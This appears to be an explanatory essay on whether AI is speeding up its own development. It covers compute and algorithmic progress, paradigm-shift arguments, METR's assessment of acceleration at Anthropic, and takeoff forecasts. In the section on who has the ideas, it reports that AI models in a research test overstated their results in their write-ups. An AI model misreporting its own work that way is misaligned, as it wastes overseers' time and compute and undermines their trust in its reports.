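| Epoch AI | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 59% |

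Slower compute growth could slow AI progress by more than compute's direct contribution suggests, because finding better methods may also require compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find these methods by running experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, even though methods account for nearly half of the horizon's growth. If human researchers' work also contributes, the drop is about 45% instead of 50%. If OpenAI's compute follows the company's 2025 projection, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 in the model instead of 2029. The model leaves AI labour out of research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, so its results can't count as evidence against one.

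The recent speed-up in horizons is a partial exception, since *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds no matching speed-up in compute behind it.

### How much of it is data?

Much of the gain attributed to better methods may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, with Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test for that. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore reflects a change in training data.

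*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, trained small models that paired old and new designs with old and new datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

The experimenters warn against concluding that design work hardly mattered. Very large training runs tend to fail, for instance because the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the memory runs out, and much design research removes such obstacles. Such a method saves no compute on a small model but makes it possible to use a hundred times more chips, and the resulting gain is then attributed to the chips in an efficiency figure. Clean data may also matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to absorb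 a lot of bad data.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

When we measure progress in effective compute, we assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that each further step in performance takes ten times as much compute as the last with an old design, but only five times as much with a new one.

| Step in performance | Compute with the old design | Compute with the new design | Saving |
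|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 8-fold |
| 4 | 10,000 | 625 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 10 billion | 9.8 million | about 1,000-fold |

If a laboratory made a single discovery before the first step, then climbed one step a year only by buying chips, anyone measuring the saving would report that methods were improving twofold a year. That measured progress would stop if the laboratory stopped buying chips.

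Something like this seems to have happened with the transformer. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to larger scales, the researchers estimated that transformers would reduce compute about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017, and that an early form of the transformer would reduce it 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

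A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, added another 3.7-fold. All the other changes together added 2.6-fold. The reconstructed total is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At the smallest scales, total progress was under 100-fold. The older estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and better data might explain the difference.

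As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the largest scale to which people have extrapolated them, and the savings could grow differently over that range. Still, only a large error would remove the effect, since the saving more than tripled within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

The rate of progress in methods depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM rises 63% a year, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

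This is a problem for estimates of r, the returns to research, because they are based on attributing efficiency gains to researchers when those gains may have come from scaling up one or two old ideas. For this reason, Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and led the 2024 study, now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, although his higher estimate of software progress would by itself raise r.

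Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability unchanged, while raising T to 100 instead increases it a hundredfold. Automated researchers could therefore produce much better methods that wouldn't raise capability until more chips were available.

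They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that laboratories may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different things, and we can't tell from past data how much they would find.

### Did the discoveries need the compute?

A method whose benefits depend on scale can still be discovered without it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reviews which advances show up in small models and reports tests on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three changes that work at any size together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold. They were a way of keeping the numbers inside a network stable, a way of marking the positions of words, and a faster way of computing attention, which a transformer uses to relate words to each other.

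The transformer, which Josephson classes as dependent on compute, makes large models 10 to 50 times more efficient. Another example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019. It didn't improve the training efficiency of the small model, but became important once large models ran short of memory. Josephson roughly estimates that advances that need scale account for perhaps 99% of all past gains.

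That 99% comes almost entirely from the transformer and its derivatives, so it is close to a sample of one. The LSTM comparison also casts doubt on the classification, because the transformer was already several times more efficient in models with a few million weights, and a researcher with modest hardware could have noticed that. Scale seems to have been needed more to exploit the transformer than to find it, which fits Barnett's result that half of the innovations in two leading models needed little compute to develop.

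The next big advance might be a method that does worse than existing ones in small tests and overtakes them only at large scale, a possibility raised by Gundlach and colleagues. A laboratory with too few chips to run large tests would discard such a method. The opposite does happen. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small experiments and failed in large ones.

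Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. Experiments of this size would let AI researchers there make more progress with fixed compute than the history of full-scale runs suggests, though they would still compete for chips.

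DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, is a useful test of whether a shortage of compute prevents good research, because export controls limited its developer's access to the best chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. The shortage didn't prevent good research. But the methods that most helped DeepSeek work best in large models, and 2.8 million chip-hours is a small amount only by the standards of the richest companies.

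### Where effective compute breaks down

A better method's effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would need to match it. Sometimes no amount would be enough. Suppose an old approach scores 80 − 80/√C on some test, where C is its compute. It gets 72 points with 100 units, 79.2 with 10,000 and 79.92 with a million, but never reaches 80. A new approach running on 100 units might improve from 79.2 points to 79.92, which raises its multiplier over the old approach from 100 to 10,000. If it gains another tenth of a point, it scores 80.02, and the multiplier is undefined because the old approach can't reach that score with any amount of compute.

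*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early version of this point. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The paper warned that this figure leaves out the advances that made AlexNet's performance possible. Compared with earlier approaches, the gain would have been astronomically large, perhaps too large to be meaningful.

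Efficiency gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, don't show how close a developer is to a more capable model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the original training compute, which looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. That gain helps anyone who wants a less expensive copy of the teacher, but a developer can't use it to go beyond the teacher.

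A new paradigm can also make progress look smaller than it is. Davidson has described one in which each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, ten years of progress is a ten-billion-fold gain on the old scale. The same gain would take only three and a third doublings in the new paradigm, so someone measuring on the new scale would record about a tenfold increase.

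For the same reason, an r estimated from language models describes how research responds to effort within the present approach. We can't infer from it whether research under another approach would become difficult earlier or later.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden change of paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that large language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He expects it to come from a new paradigm, a learning algorithm similar to the human brain's.

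Byrnes cites the brain as proof that the algorithm exists. People invented farming, science and rockets with a brain that evolution had shaped for life on the savannah, and that had changed rather little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Its design must be fairly simple, since it fits into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also has to describe the rest of the body. Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats one basic structure about 100 million times. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet, and that huge amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence in language models.

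He thinks training such a system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute GPT-4 used in 2022. One gaming graphics card might be enough, although he expects developers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a few weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that.

Once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he expects it to need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. He reads the AI 2027 scenario as putting the equivalent gap at millions of person-years. He expects the step from those first signs to superintelligence to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

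Byrnes's reason is that language models became useful early by imitating human writing, so a new approach will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself, and any obstacle that would stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably stop it from reaching human understanding too. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The hard part was getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and going beyond that took little extra work.

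This takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. Most writers attribute a fast takeoff to AI multiplying the effort, but Byrnes attributes it to low recalcitrance. In his account, the decisive change would already have happened by the time the system could do excellent AI research.

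### Would it pass through a middling stage?

Other safety researchers answered Byrnes with a version of Christiano's old argument, that somebody will have a worse form of a new paradigm before anyone has the complete one. The worse form would probably waste a lot of compute, so it would do something impressive in a large data centre long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. One critic expected it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could create a superintelligence with a gaming card. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

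This reply is stronger against a surprise from a small group than against a fast takeoff inside a big company. Suppose the first working version needs 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes expects. Closing that gap would take about six years if efficiency rose 3-fold a year, or three years if it rose 10-fold, so there would be plenty of warning before anyone could build a superintelligence in a basement. But 1,000 times Byrnes's figure is only as much compute as GPT-4 used, and the leading companies now have far more. They could train the inefficient version at once and then make it much larger.

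The critic also questioned the AlphaZero comparison. Each tenfold increase in compute seems to have improved such programs by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength, so going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that is matching the best people at intellectual work, the critic expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take roughly 40,000 times as much.

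Another argument comes from evolution, which can only keep changes that help immediately. The brain's algorithm must therefore have developed from many parts that were each useful, so engineers should find useful partial versions too. This argument is suggestive, but it depends on the order in which engineers discover the parts. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece, even though the earlier engines it developed from all worked.

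Byrnes replied that middling versions may exist without ever being impressive. He also doubts that grafting parts of the brain onto language models would help, since researchers already know about most of the useful parts. If he is right about the threshold, outsiders would see a sudden change, but the people building the system could watch it improve. Their warning time would depend on how fast they chose to scale it up.

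The critic put the chance of a small team jumping from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks at about 3%. For a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, the critic estimated about 10% before AI research is fully automated and 20% before AI becomes vastly superhuman. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can reject Byrnes's scenario and still see a fair chance of a sudden jump.

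### How long would a new paradigm take?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that powerful AI need not be far away even if language models fall short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no known lifespan. Under this rule, something that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The transformer has been around for nine years, so it has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of lasting another three. That leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years, and a 50% chance within nine. The same rule gives about a 25% chance that an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, will arrive within five years.

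The rule uses no evidence specific to AI. Its answer depends on which discovery you count from, and it assumes that one more advance of that size would be enough. Alexander treats the result as an upper bound on the wait because the number of researchers has grown so fast, but harder discoveries could cancel that out. The calculation is most useful as a reply to anyone who is sure that a missing paradigm means decades of safety.

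His point about scale is more persuasive. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a new paradigm discovered in 2030 could receive enormous amounts of compute almost immediately. Alexander expects companies to stick with language models while more compute keeps improving them. If those improvements stop, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already have, and then progress would resume at about the old pace.

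In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm was 5 to 25 years away, which roughly agrees with Alexander. They disagree about how fast AI would progress after it arrives. Alexander gives little reason to expect a new paradigm to continue at the old pace. An approach that needs much less compute to learn could exceed the old trend as soon as someone ran it in a large data centre.

### What would count as evidence, and could AI find it?

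Byrnes's view would gain support if language models stopped improving at long, open-ended projects while their developers kept adding compute. His example is starting a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Small systems that learn difficult skills from very little data, without copying people, would support him more directly. The critics' view would gain support if language models came to automate AI research, or if each new approach first worked at great expense and then became cheaper. One participant in the debate proposed a deadline of 2030 to 2032, because compute growth must slow by about then. If language models had not automated AI research by that time, a new paradigm would look necessary.

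The evidence so far somewhat favours the critics, who correctly predicted enormous investment in imperfect AI. One of them counted this as only about two-to-one evidence against a sudden jump, because Byrnes's scenario is compatible with almost any amount of investment in language models. Byrnes also predicts that the next paradigm will look obscure until shortly before it matters, so the lack of an obvious candidate is very weak evidence against his view.

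Alternatively, AI researchers built on language models might find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects language models to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine.

Much depends on how quickly automated researchers could tell whether an idea works. They are well suited to improving a dataset, because they can train a model on each version and compare the scores. A new paradigm may score worse than language models for years, so an AI that keeps only what improves the score would discard it, as would a laboratory with too few chips. To find one, an AI would need the judgement to persist with an approach that still scored worse.

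## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR studied the company for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI. People still direct the research, so it isn't fully automated. The doubling is a rough estimate, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence for it secret.

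### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what the team could see, which included test scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and measurements of how much more efficient the company's training had become. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

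METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion.

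Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is believable, but an outsider would need the estimates of progress in methods to calculate r, the returns to research, for a leading company.

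### How much faster?

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's version, each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points, so if scores rise twice as fast, effective compute is doubling twice as often.

METR found that this score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

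Anthropic's unreleased models affected this result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical document for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Their scores made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

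| Measurement | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | about 2 |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

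The team's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most members thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The index may exaggerate the change because its tasks have answers that are easy to check. METR also gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company had gained 10 points a year when 14 was normal for the industry, a rise to 19 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier pace but only 1.4 times the industry norm. But some of the growth rates that METR examined had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

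OpenAI's progress has sped up much less, if it has sped up at all. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, which may be partly because the two versions differ.

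### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup was not caused by faster growth in training compute. Training compute was growing and contributing to progress, but it had also been doing so before October 2025.

This finding does not cover compute for experiments. Anthropic's research budget is growing fast, and if its spending on experiments grew faster than before, researchers could have tested more ideas even without help from AI.

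METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace and other causes 0.2 times. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old pace, AI would have added about 0.24 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Readers can't evaluate the 80% figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they try far more.

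A new way of training models could also make progress faster without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and none on the fourth. The best-fitting explanation was that "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Developers had started to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months. If Anthropic made a similar change of method in 2025, its effect on the index would look much like the effect of AI doing research.

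The clearest test of whether AI is speeding up its own development would be to take the newest AI away from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and compare their results with those of the other teams. Competing companies have little reason to do this, so most of the evidence comes from asking researchers how much AI helps them.

### Why a twelvefold gain can mean a doubling

In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work in October. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort.

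However, a twelvefold gain for each researcher could be compatible with a mere doubling for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in an essay about the METR study. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. Better methods provide only part of the growth in effective compute. If they provide half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.
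2. Researchers' work is only part of what it takes to find better methods, because ideas need testing. With σ = 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, research effort is the square root of the two multiplied together. Tripling effort with no extra compute for experiments then takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace.

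Cotra gives a range for each step. The first two steps give a labour gain of 4 to 9 times, and the third raises it to perhaps 10 times. That is close to the staff's figure, but the uncertainty is so wide that the agreement may be a coincidence.

The second step depends on how well labour can replace compute, which nobody knows. The table shows what a twelvefold gain in labour would do at different values of σ. It leaves out the third step and again assumes that methods provide half of all progress.

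| σ | Research effort | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 5.0 times | 3.0 times |

All four results lie within the range that METR considers possible. But if the pace really has doubled, and extra labour is the only reason, σ can't be as low as 0.5, because the ceiling on research effort would then keep the overall speedup below 1.5 times. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the most severe compute bottleneck. The evidence would be stronger if METR had been able to publish how fast Anthropic's experiment compute was growing.

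The twelvefold figure may also be far too high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When code is easier to write, people also write code that is hardly worth writing. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them.

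In November 2026, OpenAI reported what its research staff said they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's compute. If a team of 60 with these agents gets as much done as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

That is far from 12. The question was hypothetical, the two companies use different models, and losing 40 colleagues would disrupt a team in ways unrelated to output. Still, a gap this large suggests that researchers do not know how much AI helps them, even when they use it all day.

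### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that each of the company's engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Even so, Kwa (2026) argues that writing eight times as much code implies that each researcher is more than twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple version of the argument combines coding with all other research work as in the σ = 1 case. If the other work stays the same and coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles total output. With a weight of one half, output rises to 2.8 times its original level. Others at METR disagree with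 Kwa's conclusion, which depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. AI tends to make code longer, which increases the amount of code without adding value.

Tom's Hardware reports more of Anthropic's results. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

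The last result is impressive, but it comes from the kind of task that suits AI best, where a computer can measure every attempt exactly. It also doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast, because engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from code that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) has the most detailed account of which research tasks AI can finish without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work.

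| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. In a hypothetical example, agents succeed more often at monitoring than at writing code to run models. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are coding, the average success rate is 52%. If researchers learn to hand over three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to about 66%, even though the agents have not improved.

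Two of the low figures are for work that matters to the feedback loops. One is for work on training environments, which supply harder problems for the next model. The other is for writing better code to run models, which raises efficiency, the weaker of the two returns in Tadepalli's model.

Even so, researchers at OpenAI use the agents heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from about half a day in May. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model.

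An agent that works for 5.7 days does not do the same amount of research as a person would in that time. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed at about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked alone. Human direction evidently makes a big difference. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report, also predicted that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

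### Who has the ideas?

At both companies, the important ideas still come mainly from people. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said that Codex had contributed key insights. Another said that a person had come up with the main idea, but that it had only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

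METR also heard at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

These accounts come from people judging their own importance, so a direct test is more convincing. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test that asked two models to come up with a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

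Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which came closer but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results measure their ability to reproduce an invention more than their ability to make one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

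These tests covered only one training method and two research questions, and they used older models than the ones Anthropic's staff used in October. Still, the results contrast sharply with the companies' figures. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, which is most of what the companies measure, but they failed at deciding what to try and recognising whether it had worked.

The exaggerated write-ups could waste researchers' time and scarce compute as companies automate more research. If one experiment in 20 gives a real improvement and an AI reports three, people have to repeat the work to find out which one is real. OpenAI's researchers already complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close checking before anyone tries it at a larger scale. One pretraining researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve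 attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

Researchers can also look for an acceleration in public records of discoveries, without relying on what companies choose to publish. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time to see whether language models had raised it. METR had earlier separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

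Counting discoveries has the advantage of measuring results instead of effort. But public records leave out discoveries that companies keep secret, which in AI include many of the most valuable methods. A rise in mathematical discoveries also wouldn't show that AI development was speeding up.

### Will the speed-up last?

So far, Anthropic's progress looks like a one-off speed-up. The pace roughly doubled and then held for a year. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising. Given the uncertainty METR reports, a year of data is too little to tell whether it is still rising.

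Even the new pace would be hard to sustain. In Jones's growth equation, progress in methods can stay three times as fast only if research effort also *grows* three times as fast, because the problems get harder three times as fast. Staff at leading laboratories had been doubling every 9.7 months. If that growth sustained the old pace, research labour would now have to double about every three months, or grow about 13-fold a year. No company can hire that quickly, so almost all of the growth would have to come from AI.

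Either AI's help is growing at roughly this rate, or the pace will fall back. The staff polls fit the first possibility, since the reported gain rose from about 6 to about 12 within a few months, but they are the weakest evidence in the study. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the loop was not self-sustaining, using figures for models that are now out of date. Updating their estimate would require the measurements of methods that Anthropic removed.

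METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a warning sign. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

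METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public document understated the acceleration. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show it already has.

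A company could cross this threshold and still be far from an intelligence explosion. AI can double the pace by doing specified work very quickly while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. For AI to double the pace again, it would have to take over some of that choosing and judging, which is where it did worst in the tests. If Anthropic's pace still rises to three or four times the old one, with compute growing no faster, that would be the first good evidence that each improvement in AI is speeding up the next.

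## What do forecasters conclude, and why do they differ?

Forecasts made in 2026 range from AI taking over AI research in 2027 to AI outperforming strong professionals at desk work around 2050. Some of that spread arises because the forecasters are predicting different events, but a good part is real disagreement about how AI research works.

### From coding to research judgement

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company. It tracks skill in coding and in what researchers call "taste", which means choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

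The model starts with coding. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace the company's whole coding staff, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. They then adjust for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that longer horizons get easier to reach.

Automated coding lets the company set up experiments faster, but it soon runs short of chips to run them on, so further gains in coding matter less. After that, progress depends mainly on taste, the skill of choosing experiments. An AI that chooses experiments twice as well gets twice as much out of the same chips. The forecasters estimate how much more a company learns from an experiment chosen by its best researcher than from one chosen by its median researcher. Eli Lifland, one of them, put this at 3.7 times and later at 4. They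 also estimate how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. An AI that can do all the coding and has the taste of the best human is called a Superhuman AI Researcher.

From then on, AI improves itself without people, and the question in the model is whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs of December 2025, it doesn't. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before, though successive doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. This test is similar to checking whether r is above 1, except that the AI workforce gets better at choosing experiments instead of getting bigger.

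Takeoff in the model can still be quick when that loop is slowing, because the company keeps buying compute. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the forecasters say the rest are their own guesses.

### Four forecasts in eleven months

The table gives median dates for Lifland and for Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project. The last row is for a later and harder milestone than the others.

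| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 | less help expected from early AI |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding speed-ups and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

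With Lifland's inputs, the December model added roughly five years to the group's previous forecast. Two of those years came from expecting less help from early AI. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised estimates of time horizons each added about a year.

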